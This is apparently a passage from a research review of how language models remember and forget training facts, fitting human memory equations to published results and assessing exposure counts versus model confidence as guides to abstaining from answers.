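Later training can erase some of what a model learned earlier. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) found that models forget less of the material that was already in their pretraining data. They trained small models on web text, then on text about music, then on text about chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the music text into the web text.

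Models with and without this early exposure predicted music text about equally well right after the music stage. A difference appeared only after the chemistry stage, when the models with early exposure predicted music text better.

In another comparison, every model saw each music document exactly once, either in the web stage or in the music stage. Moving documents to the web stage made the models worse at music right after the music stage, but better after the later chemistry stage. Base-level activation, which favors recent exposures, cannot explain this.

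The result looks like the human spacing effect, with performance worse at first and better later. But no document appeared twice, so the experiment did not space out repetitions of any particular fact. The researchers measured how well the models predicted music text in general and did not test recall of facts.

Feng and colleagues propose an explanation based on a simplified linear network. If the network is first trained on music after pretraining, it adapts by changing features that it also uses for other text, and later training changes those features again. Training on music during pretraining lets the network form separate features for music, which later training on chemistry doesn't change. If this holds for large models, an exposure in pretraining could protect a fact in a way that can't be predicted from the exposure's age or the cumulative learning rate since then.

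### Familiar names in a supplied document

Familiarity can help a model even when it does not need to recall anything. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) has 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia excerpts, along with ten fictitious versions of each excerpt that use invented names, dates and numbers. The models had to answer from the excerpt in the prompt. All nine did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

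If exposure during training produced this advantage, it should be larger for excerpts with more common names. Tighidet and colleagues tested this for Olmo 3 7B Think by counting how often the names appeared in its training data. The correlation between the logarithm of the average count and the size of the advantage was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). Name frequency did not clearly predict the advantage, and the estimated correlation was slightly negative instead of positive.

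This is consistent with the evidence that frequency predicts recall. The excerpt contained the information needed for the answer, so the model didn't have to recall it. When models got a fictitious reasoning question wrong, they gave the answer from the real excerpt only 1% to 3% of the time, so these errors rarely came from recalling the real facts. The researchers counted names, which is a poor substitute for counting exposures to the facts in the questions. They also deliberately chose famous topics, so even the least common of these names may have appeared in Olmo's training data often enough that further exposure made no difference.

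## Do the human memory equations fit a language model as a whole?

The human memory equations do not fit a language model with the constants that psychologists use for people, but they might with new constants and a few changes. No published study appears to have fitted base-level activation to a language model's recorded training exposures, so the best available check is to work back from published results to the constants the equations would need. These calculations suggest that the equations should account for what a model has learned from related text, and should measure an exposure's age by the learning rates used after it. The equations also lack a term for competition over a model's limited capacity.

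### What researchers have fitted instead

Cao and colleagues plan to fit ACT-R using facts supplied in the prompt. So far they have used the theory only to justify their measure, the model's log-odds of calling a fact old or new.

Several other projects have found or fitted power laws in similar settings. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) found that traces of a prompt fade from a model's activations at close to a power law as more text follows. Reading a prompt does not change the weights, so this is a different kind of forgetting. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) reproduced a human-like forgetting curve for 1,000 facts in a searchable store of sentences, but its program had already multiplied the retrieval scores by a power law of age. *The Price of Meaning* (2026) modeled accuracy on PopQA as a power law of the number of similar texts in Wikipedia, rather than of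 time.

*FOREVER* (2026) comes closer, because it measured forgetting during training. As a small Qwen3 model learned one task after another, its loss on the earlier tasks rose about seven times faster per step at first than later. Human forgetting also slows over time, but almost any mixture of fast and slow processes would produce the same pattern.

### How steep is the recall curve?

For facts with histories of equal length, ACT-R predicts that the log-odds of recall rise by 1/s each time ln n rises by 1, where n is the number of exposures and s is the noise parameter. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, recall rose from 20% to 80% as the number of exposures rose from about 10 to 100. The log-odds went from −1.39 to 1.39, a rise of 2.77, while ln n rose by 2.30. The slope is therefore about 1.2, and s is about 0.8.

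The table applies the same conversion to other results. These are rough calculations from a few published numbers, not fits to the data.

| Evidence | Change in recall | Slope (1/s) | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, usual ACT-R settings | – | 2.5–4 | 0.25–0.4 |
| Gu, Lyu and colleagues, invented biographies | 0.4% to 58% between 200 and 450 exposures | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Lu and Zhang, invented biographies in web text | 20% to 80% between 10 and 100 exposures | 1.2 | 0.8 |
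| Kandpal and colleagues, trivia questions | 25% to 55% between 10 and 10,000 documents | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Smith and colleagues, scholarly references | 0.46 in log-odds per tenfold increase in works | 0.20 | 5.0 |

The higher human value comes from *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks* (2013), which describes s = 0.4 and d = 0.5 as fairly standard.

The noise parameter values for language models differ by a factor of almost 40, so no single value fits them all. Part of the spread comes from the experiments themselves. Gu, Lyu and colleagues gave each person more exposures by raising the share of biographies in the training text, which also left less web text to compete with them. Their curve is therefore steeper than exposure alone would make it.

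The value from Smith and colleagues is not comparable with the human one because their formula uses the number of works on a topic, not the number of exposures to a fact. If exposures grow only as the 0.36 power of the number of works, which would reconcile this result with Gu and Lyu's, the slope per exposure is 0.55 and s falls to 1.8. The fit also pools 16 models trained on different data and scores only the references that each model produced.

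Partial credit for nearly correct references does not explain the shallow slope. When Smith and colleagues counted only the exact title of a real paper as correct, the slope was 0.52 per tenfold increase, which gives an s of about 4.4.

### Allowing for what the model already knows

If a model has no earlier support for a text, ACT-R predicts that the effect of adding copies to the training data grows with the logarithm of their number. For the documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted into OLMo 2's training data, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies instead. This mismatch may not count against ACT-R, because a model trained on a new scientific paper has already been trained on thousands of similar ones.

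One way to include this is to add a background term, K, to the sum of exposures:

log-odds of recall = (ln(K + t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ) − τ)/s

The other symbols mean the same as before. When K is large compared with the other terms, the logarithm is almost a straight line, so each exposure adds about the same amount. When K is close to zero, the equation is the original one.

This version agrees reasonably well with the copies experiment if we set s = 0.25 and treat log-odds and log-likelihood as interchangeable. If one copy raises the log-likelihood by 0.023 per token, the equation predicts gains of 0.35 for 16 copies and 0.68 for 32, while Banaei and colleagues measured 0.33 and 0.73.

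Xu and colleagues provide another check. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on the same links from search queries to web pages for one, two, four and eight passes, with two exposures per pass, and measured how often it ranked the right page first. The equations fit these results closely with a background worth about 14 exposures and an s of 0.28.

| Exposures | Measured accuracy | Equation with background |
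|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 26.2% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| 16 | 67.4% | 67.4% |

The original equation fits less well. It predicts the same rise in log-odds for each doubling, but the measured rises were 0.32, 0.68 and 1.09. Guessing could explain some of this variation, since the model was right 12.6% of the time before it saw any of these links. Even with 12.6% as the guessing rate, the rises are still unequal, at 0.62, 0.97 and 1.25.

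The agreement is weak evidence, because an equation with three adjustable values can easily fit five points. The fit also leaves out forgetting, even though the runs with more exposures were longer. Still, both noise parameters are close to human values, which suggests that some of the apparent mismatch comes from treating every fact as if the model had no background knowledge of it. The logarithm works better for the invented biographies, which had little background. A straight line through Lu and Zhang's two points, plotted against the number of exposures, would give 16% recall for facts that never appeared, but their model rarely learned facts even after eight exposures.

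### How fast does an exposure lose weight?

The decay parameter is harder to convert because the conversion depends on whether K is large or small. In Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the remaining share of a fact's peak gain fell by an amount *a*, between 0.14 and 0.26, for each tenfold increase in elapsed steps.

Under the original equation, the decay parameter would be

d = s × a × G/2.3

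where G is the peak gain in natural logarithms. With a = 0.25 and Lu and Zhang's s of 0.8, a gain of 1 gives d = 0.09. To reach the usual human value of 0.5, G would have to be about 5.8, meaning that the exposures made the answer more than 300 times as probable. The calculation also combines constants from two very different experiments.

With a large background, the remaining gain should fall as a power law with exponent d. A straight line against the logarithm of time is not quite a power law, so the exponent changes as the gain shrinks. With a = 0.25, the exponent is 0.22 when half the gain remains and 0.43 when a quarter remains. On this reading, d approaches the human value as the memory gets older.

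The documents in OLMo 2 allow a more direct comparison between a power law and an exponential. In the table below, both curves start at 100% after 495 updates and pass through 19% after 14,000. The measured values come from ranges of ages, so each row uses the middle of its range.

| Updates since the exposure | Measured effect | Power law, d = 0.5 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 495 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
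| 1,500 | 68% | 58% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 32% | 58% |
| 14,000 | 19% | 19% | 19% |

The power law is closer, and its exponent matches the standard human value. But the measured curve is flatter than the power law at first and steeper later, as in the experiment with invented facts. A mixture of documents that each faded exponentially at a different speed could also produce this curve. The updates in the table took place while the learning rate fell to zero, so they can't show how fast a document would fade at a constant learning rate.

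### Facts repeated at a fixed rate

The choice between a power law and an exponential matters most for rare facts. Suppose a fact appears once every g steps, and the test comes just before the next exposure. After n exposures, their ages are g, 2g, 3g and so on up to ng. Under a power law with d below 1, their total strength is approximately

g⁻ᵈ × n¹⁻ᵈ/(1 − d)

This total grows without limit as n increases. Activation is its logarithm, so each doubling of training adds (1 − d) × ln 2. Every repeated fact therefore crosses the retrieval threshold if training lasts long enough, although rare facts may take extremely long. The amount of training needed is proportional to g^(1/(1−d)). With d = 0.5, a fact that appears a tenth as often needs 100 times as much training and ten times as many exposures.

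Under exponential forgetting at rate k, each exposure contributes e⁻ᵏᵗ, where t is its age, and the total approaches a ceiling:

1/(eᵏᵍ − 1)

If the ceiling is far below the threshold, further training at the same rate will not help. The table shows the difference for a fact that appears every 5,000 steps. Ages are in thousands of steps, and the exponential trace halves every 1,000 steps.

| Exposures so far | Total under a power law, d = 0.5 | Total under an exponential |
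|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 8.3 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 0.032 |

A power law with d above 1 also levels off, so this comparison distinguishes between slow and fast forgetting as well as between the two formulas.

Gao and colleagues derived a similar ceiling for their mathematical model of a single memory. If the memory loses a fraction f of its strength at each step, each exposure closes a fraction η of the remaining distance to the target, and p is the chance of an exposure at any step, the average strength settles at

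(1 − f)ηp / (f + (1 − f)ηp)

With η = 0.2 and f = 0.01, a memory that comes up every 20 steps on average settles at about 50% of full strength, and one that comes up every 200 steps settles at 9%. Early in training, before much has faded, strength depends mainly on the number of exposures. In a short experiment, only the count might therefore seem to matter, even if the strength of rare facts would later level off.

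### Do rare facts hit a ceiling?

Gu, Lyu and colleagues found what seems to be a threshold in the rate of exposure, since 16 times as much training at the same rate hardly helped their small model.

The size of this conflict with a power law depends on the noise parameter, s. If d = 0.5, sixteen times as much training adds 1.39 to activation. With the s of 0.14 implied by the same experiment, recall should have risen from 0.4% to about 99%. With Lu and Zhang's s of 0.8, it should have risen to only about 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from no learning. The value of 0.14 is the better choice because it comes from the same models and facts. It is probably too low, since it also reflects the reduced competition from web text, but s would have to be several times larger to remove the conflict.

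In Xu and colleagues' longer runs, the average gain in log-likelihood showed no sign of leveling off. It was 1.50 after two exposures, 2.27 after four, 3.63 after eight and 5.39 after 16. In related runs, links lost about 30% of their gain on the first token of the page code as the cumulative learning rate after their first exposure went from 0.035 to 0.21. If that loss were exponential, about 40% of the gain would fade between passes. If each pass also contributed equally, the total gain would level off at about 2.5 times the gain from the first pass. The actual total had reached 3.6 times that gain after eight passes.

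Repetition might also make a link more durable, which this calculation does not account for. The links appeared much more often than a rare fact would in web text, so the runs did not test the rarest facts.

Gao and colleagues found something like a threshold in their small neural network. With weight decay of 1.2% per step, the share of the rarer chosen codes that the network retained rose from 1% to 82% when the chosen codes were shown about 3.4 times as often. Without weight decay, the same change made hardly any difference to the chosen codes. The simple formula did not predict where the threshold would be. In theory, the frequency a memory needs should be about proportional to the decay rate, but in the network it grew as roughly the cube of the decay rate.

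The results do not support one forgetting curve for every model and fact. The ceiling in Gu, Lyu and colleagues' experiment could also have arisen because the model's limited capacity was more useful for other things.

### Predicting retention from the optimizer

Another approach starts from the training algorithm instead of human memory. Lu and Zhang describe each exposure under Adam as a step toward a threshold for recall, but leave out forgetting. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) gives a formula for how much of each step lasts.

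To make a training re-evaluation curve, researchers run a finished model again on every batch of its training data, in the original order, and plot the loss. The curve has a valley at the batches the model retained best. It would be flat if the model had retained all its data equally well. The researchers measured about 600 of these curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

The models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Because the weights shrink slightly before each new update, their final values are a weighted sum of all the updates. If ηᵢ is the learning rate at step i, ω is the weight decay setting and T is the last step, the weight of update i is

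cᵢ = ηᵢω × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁ω) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂ω) × … × (1 − η_Tω)

The first factor measures how strongly the update initially changed the weights. The other factors measure how much of that change remains after later shrinking. For realistic settings, the product of these other factors is very close to e^(−ωΛ), where Λ is the cumulative learning rate after the update. Weight decay thus produces exponential forgetting, with Λ in place of time.

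The timescale of this forgetting, as a fraction of the run, is 1/(ηωT), where η is the peak learning rate. The table shows the weight of updates at different points when the timescale is 0.3, relative to the most heavily weighted update in the same run.

| Point in the run | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 70% |
| 50% | 19% | 99% |
| 70% | 37% | 78% |
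| 90% | 72% | 30% |

The latest data count most when the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls during training, the updates around the middle count most because the late ones are small.

Weight decay alone did not predict the curves. Early batches had less influence than their weights implied, and Bergsma and colleagues attribute this to drift. As the rest of the model changes, the weight values that best suited an early batch change as well, so an old update can survive in the weights and no longer help. They therefore multiply by a power of the training fraction x, which runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end:

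predicted loss = 1 − c(x)^0.5 × xᵐ

Here c(x) is the rescaled weight of the update at point x, and the loss is on a relative scale where 1 means no special retention. The exponent m depends on the timescale and on training tokens per parameter. The researchers fitted this dependence on models with 111 million parameters and used it to predict the curves of models up to 30 times larger. The correlation between the predicted and actual curves was about 0.98.

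A comparison of two 3.9-billion-parameter models shows why the training fraction matters. Both trained on the same data with the same settings, but one started from scratch and the other from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The curves had different shapes, as the formula predicted, even though the weights c were identical.

Bergsma and colleagues also tested whether the valley is a good place for important data. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models with 610 million parameters and placed five billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time. The models predicted code best when this text was at the lowest part of the curve. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, and the best place for the code-rich text was before the drop.

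The formula may also explain why training Llama 3 on school mathematics problems at the very end helped the 8-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test but not the 405-billion-parameter one. For the large model, this phase lasted only about three steps, at a learning rate close to zero.

The formula has large gaps as a forecast of factual recall. It predicts the shape of the curve but not its depth, so it can rank training positions but cannot measure how much each one matters. It averages the loss over whole batches and treats each batch as a single exposure. Nobody has tested whether facts in the valley are easier to recall. But it predicts the effect of timing from settings that developers choose in advance, which ACT-R does not do.

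### Adaptation, optimization or interference?

Even a good fit would not explain why language models remember and forget as they do. Anderson explains human memory as an adaptation to the environment. Cao and colleagues see a link with language models, because training to predict the next token also rewards a model for learning what is likely to come up.

Adaptation plausibly explains the effect of frequency. Gu, Lyu and colleagues' knapsack theory, in which a model stores the facts that most improve its predictions, is close to Anderson's reasoning. Adaptation explains forgetting much less well. A model ideally adapted to shuffled text would ignore the age of exposures, so its decay parameter would be zero, but checkpoints show that the effect of an exposure fades.

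The training algorithm explains the fading better. Xu and colleagues predicted it from the cumulative learning rate, and the drift in Bergsma and colleagues' theory also builds up with later learning rates. Weight decay is not the main cause in every model. Xu and colleagues saw rapid forgetting without it, and in OLMo 2 it was far too weak to explain how much the early documents faded.

These two explanations may be compatible. Developers try many learning rates and weight decay settings and keep those that give the best predictions. Bergsma and colleagues cite work on image models in which the best timescale stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If developers choose schedules that make good use of all the data, the finished model could look well adapted even though the algorithm doesn't estimate which memories will be useful. This would fit OLMo 2, in which early and late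 documents ended up with nearly equal influence, but nobody has tested the idea.

Interference under limited capacity explains why the number of exposures is sometimes not enough, and it accounts for both Gu, Lyu and colleagues' ceiling and the effect of model size that Smith and colleagues found. But larger models can also do better when there is spare capacity. In Xu and colleagues' tests with eight million pages, two exposures raised the log-likelihood of a link by 1.5 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 5.5 in one with 14 billion. The gains were almost the same with two million or 32 million pages, so the larger model's advantage came from learning more per exposure.

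Extra exposures could replace extra parameters. After 16 exposures, the smallest model ranked the right page first for 67% of the practiced links, compared with 64% for the largest model after two exposures, and it used about a quarter of the computation. The smallest model was then storing about 0.69 bits per parameter, well below the maximum of 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

A shortage of capacity is thus a more convincing explanation for very small models and for training text full of other useful material. In models with spare capacity, the size of each update and the amount of training after it seem to matter more.

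### A decisive test

A good test would begin with several thousand invented facts. Researchers would randomly assign each fact a number of exposures, the gaps between them and the time of the last exposure. Random assignment matters because, in natural text, common facts also tend to have more recent exposures, clearer wording and more related material. Every group of facts would use the same mix of wordings.

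Testing whether steps or cumulative learning rate is the better measure of an exposure's age would require at least two training runs, one with a constant learning rate and one with a falling rate. The constant-rate run isn't enough by itself because the two measures are proportional in it. If steps are the better measure, exposures that were equally strong at first should fade equally over the same number of steps in both runs. Repeating the runs without weight decay and with a larger model would help separate the possible causes of forgetting.

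Testing recall at many checkpoints, with several wordings and repeated samples, would give a probability for each fact. Researchers could then compare different equations on the same histories. Schill lists several candidates from research on people, which could compete with the ACT-R sum:

- a single exponential
- a cascade of memory stores that leak at different speeds
- counts of exposures within recent windows of time

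Bergsma and colleagues' weights, a version of ACT-R with a background term, and the plain number of exposures should also be included.

The fair way to compare these equations is to fit them to some of the facts and score their predictions on the others. A harder test would be to predict recall for a whole training run with a learning-rate schedule not used in the fitting. Each group needs about 390 facts to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% recall.

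Such experiments are feasible on a single machine. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 from scratch and ran ten experiments in it at the same time. Training took 15 days on eight processors. The experiments changed 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens and otherwise had little effect on the model. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% without them. Separate short runs showed no sign that the experiments affected one another.

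One of the ten experiments adjusted how often the model saw invented facts during training. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four invented texts and had another model write 10,000 paraphrases of each. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model being trained gave to the right answers. If the probability was more than 5% below a target, the program roughly doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps. If it was more than 5% above, the program halved the number. Later in the run, the researchers limited these changes to prevent sudden jumps.

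The target rose steadily from 0 to 0.08 over the run. The final probability was 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. All the inserted text made up 0.012% of the training data, or about 0.003% for each invented text.

A constant target would make this a direct test of the forgetting curve. If total strength must stay constant and each exposure fades as a power law, the required exposure rate falls in proportion to t^(d−1), because old exposures still contribute. With d = 0.5, a fact would need half as many exposures per 1,000 steps after four times as much training. Under exponential forgetting at a constant learning rate, the required rate would soon stop falling. The published run cannot distinguish these cases because its target kept rising, its measurements were noisy, and the program adjusted all four texts together.

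## Could exposure history tell a model when to abstain?

Exposure history is a poor guide to whether a model should answer a particular question or abstain. In the studies so far, the model's own confidence predicts its mistakes better than counts from its training data do. Counts may still help with names that never appeared in training, and with forecasts made before a model exists.

### When is an answer worth the risk?

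The decision to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, express this as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

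This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues list the penalty as 2, but their formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2. At 70%, the expected score is −0.2, so the model does better by abstaining.

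A recall curve turns this threshold into a minimum number of exposures. Under the ACT-R equation, if all facts have histories of the same length, the minimum is

n₅₀ × (t/(1 − t))ˢ

where n₅₀ is the number of exposures that gives a 50% chance of recall and s is the noise parameter. The table applies this to two of the recall curves from earlier sections: Lu and Zhang's invented biographies, and the trivia questions that Kandpal and colleagues put to BLOOM.

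| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Exposures needed, invented biographies | Documents needed, trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 32 | 3,400 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 79 | 1.2 million |
| 0.9 | 9 | 200 | 400 million |

The last two figures for trivia lie far beyond the data, but the curve is so shallow that with t = 0.75, BLOOM would have to abstain on practically every trivia question. Yet it answered more than half of the common ones correctly. If the curve is shallow because facts differ in how many exposures they need, BLOOM recalls many of these facts reliably, and a rule based only on counts would make it abstain on them anyway.

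Developers also have little incentive to make models abstain. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. They suggest adding the threshold and the penalty to the instructions of existing tests, so that a model that abstains at the right times can get the best score.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a model will be wrong if it does not abstain. They start from the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It gives the chance that the next item sampled will be of a kind not seen before, which is roughly the share of items in the sample whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 12 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 12% chance of belonging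 to a new species.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Fifty famous people account for 800 of them, with 16 statements each, and another 200 people appear once each. The share of statements about people who appear once is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. If users ask about people as often as such texts mention them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday was never in the corpus. (The relevant share is of statements. As a share of people, those who appear once make up 80%.)

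Nothing about a person reveals their birthday, so a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A base model (a model before post-training) will usually guess, because it has learned to imitate text in which birthday questions mostly get an answer. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

The exact result has some correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

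u − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here u is the share of statements whose subject appears once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probability the model gives its likelier responses and how common those responses are in the training distribution. A model that said "I don't know" to all unfamiliar questions would make no errors on them, but δ would be large. The theory therefore allows abstention, but it implies that a model has to depart from imitating its training text to abstain enough.

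The corrections matter unless there is a lot of data. With u = 20% and δ = 0, the formula guarantees an error rate of at least 18% for 100 million statements, about 8% for a million, and nothing for 10,000.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to u. Such a model would have to recall nearly every fact that appeared even once, and real models fall far short of this. Lu and Zhang's small model rarely learned facts with eight exposures or fewer, so its error rate would be well above the share of facts seen once.

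The theorem assumes that the right answers follow no pattern, that each fact can be stated in only one way, that the training text contains no errors, and that users' questions have the same distribution as the text. Birthdays come close to meeting the first condition, but citizenship does not, because it can often be guessed from a person's name. The error rate can also be lower than u if users mostly ask about famous people. Because u is an average over a whole class of facts, it cannot be used to identify which questions the model should abstain from answering.

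### Would more data remove the errors?

An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024), left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate false statements. Its basic guarantee weakened as the corpus grew, unless an extra assumption was added. Das and Srivastava's *Innovation* (2026) obtains a guarantee that does not need this assumption or depend on corpus size. It defines innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. All training statements count as true, so every false statement is outside the training data. A statement outside the training data is also false with high probability, because very few of the possible new statements are true and the model cannot distinguish them from the false ones.

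More data therefore does not eliminate false statements as long as the model keeps producing new statements. Giving up calibration does not help either, unless the model also produces fewer new statements. But the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is very strong. A model trained on text saying that Paris is the capital of France could infer that Paris is in Europe. The theory also counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could have contained it, so some correct inferences would count as false.

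Another pessimistic argument comes from researchers who used computability theory to prove that every language model must give false answers to infinitely many inputs. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof but point out that an infinite set of inputs can be extremely improbable. For example, if the number 1 comes up with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on, there are infinitely many numbers above 20, but only about one draw in a million produces one of them.

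Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough correct training data can make the probability of a false answer arbitrarily small. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty response to anything else. For this to work, nearly every question up to some length must appear in the training data. There are about 10⁴³ strings of 30 letters and spaces, so the result has no direct practical use, and they do not claim that it does. They wanted to show that real errors come from data and algorithms rather than the limits of computation.

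This result is consistent with the estimate based on facts seen once, which Suzuki and colleagues place outside their scope. If a corpus were large enough to contain every likely question many times, hardly any fact would appear only once, and the lower limit on errors would be close to zero. Real corpora are far from that point because they have a long tail of rare facts.

### A count rule applied to OLMo

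The threshold rule that Liu and colleagues used to forecast OLMo's recall can also serve as an abstention rule. For English facts, the model would answer if the subject and object appeared together in at least 108 documents, and abstain otherwise.

Liu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the most correct forecasts, which is also the best threshold for abstention when t = 0.5. A wrong answer then loses 1 point, so the score is the number of right answers given minus the number of wrong answers given. This equals the number of correct forecasts minus the number of facts the model would get wrong if it never abstained, which is the same for every threshold.

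Nearly all of the rule's mistakes in English came from facts above the threshold that OLMo got wrong. An abstention rule is supposed to prevent this kind of mistake.

OLMo got 167 wrong among the 914 English facts whose names are not spelled the same in another of the study's languages. The rule would have made it abstain on 18 of these facts, 11 that it got wrong and 7 that it got right, preventing 7% of its errors.

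In Russian, the same kind of rule fails in the opposite way. OLMo recalled 336 of 1,084 facts, but only 21 facts were above the threshold. The model would answer only for those 21, so the rule prevents nearly all the errors but also blocks 319 of the 336 facts that OLMo recalled.

The table shows the total scores when t = 0.75 and a wrong answer costs 3 points. Never answering scores 0.

| Language | Always answer | Use the count rule | Answer only when right |
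|---|---|---|---|
| English | 246 | 272 | 747 |
| French | −549 | −227 | 570 |
| Russian | −1,908 | 5 | 336 |

The count rule scores better than always answering in all three languages, but it scores worse than always abstaining in French and only slightly better in Russian. Higher thresholds would suit the higher penalty better, especially in French, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate their scores. The English facts are also a weak test of the rule because so few of them are rare.

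Liu and colleagues note that some errors above the threshold may come from the question's wording rather than a failure to learn the fact.

The rule also relies on information that would not be available when a model has to answer a user's question or abstain. Liu and colleagues needed the right answer to count the documents that contain both the subject and the object. One could instead count how often the subject appears, or how often it appears with the answer the model is about to give, but those are different measures and may work less well, as the subject's count alone did for Gottesman and colleagues.

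### Counts against the model's own confidence

The probability a model gives to its answer is a signal that is available without searching the training data. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested whether counts from the training data add anything to that signal. They used RedPajama-INCITE, an open model with seven billion parameters, and indexed its 1.3-trillion-token training corpus. For each question, they counted how often the runs of one to five tokens in the question and the answer appeared in the corpus. They also had GPT-4o pick out key phrases, such as "Communist Manifesto", and counted those.

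The counts alone were weak predictors. On the two sets of general-knowledge questions, the best counts for the question's wording had an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The answer's log-probability was a better predictor on every set.

Zhang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of each. The table shows accuracy for small decision trees that used either the answer's log-probability alone or the full set of features with raw counts.

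| Questions | Log-probability of the answer | Full set of features |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The gains on the first two sets are small. The gain on NQ-Open looks large, but a plain cutoff on log-probability already reached 64.2% there, and results varied a lot between runs. The published accuracies for NQ-Open are all consistent with test sets of only 33 questions. The full set of features also included the log-probability of the question, so the counts may not account for all of the gains. For some of the wrong answers that the counts helped to catch, the model had written only "Q:", as if starting a new question, rather than a false statement.

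These counts measure familiar wording rather than exposure to a fact. A count of documents that state the fact might work better but would be much harder to obtain.

Exposure counts probably add little to the probability a model assigns to its answer. If more exposures make the right answer more probable, that probability already reflects them. It also reflects the wording of the question, interference from other facts, and later training, which counts leave out.

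### Does confidence control abstention?

A useful signal prevents errors only if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 difficult four-choice factual questions. GPT-4o first had to answer every question, and it got 63.7% right. Its probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUC of 0.90.

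The researchers then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. They told GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The model abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's general difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant documents did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The probability of answering rose gradually with confidence around that point, with the same S-shape as the ACT-R recall curve.

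To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations are accessible. They computed the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. Steering worked mostly by shifting probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and less by changing how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

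However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. It abstained on more than half of the questions, but the accuracy of its remaining answers rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, always answering would score −452 on the 1,000 questions, and GPT-4o's choices would score −102. That is a big improvement, but still worse than the 0 it would have scored by abstaining every time. The researchers had not told GPT-4o about any such penalty.

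The effect of an explicit threshold also depends on the wording of the prompt. In another part of the study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

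This study did not compare confidence with exposure counts, because outsiders have no access to GPT-4o's training data. But GPT-4o's own probabilities already have an AUC of 0.90, so there is much less room to improve them than to improve how the model uses them.

### Names that do not exist

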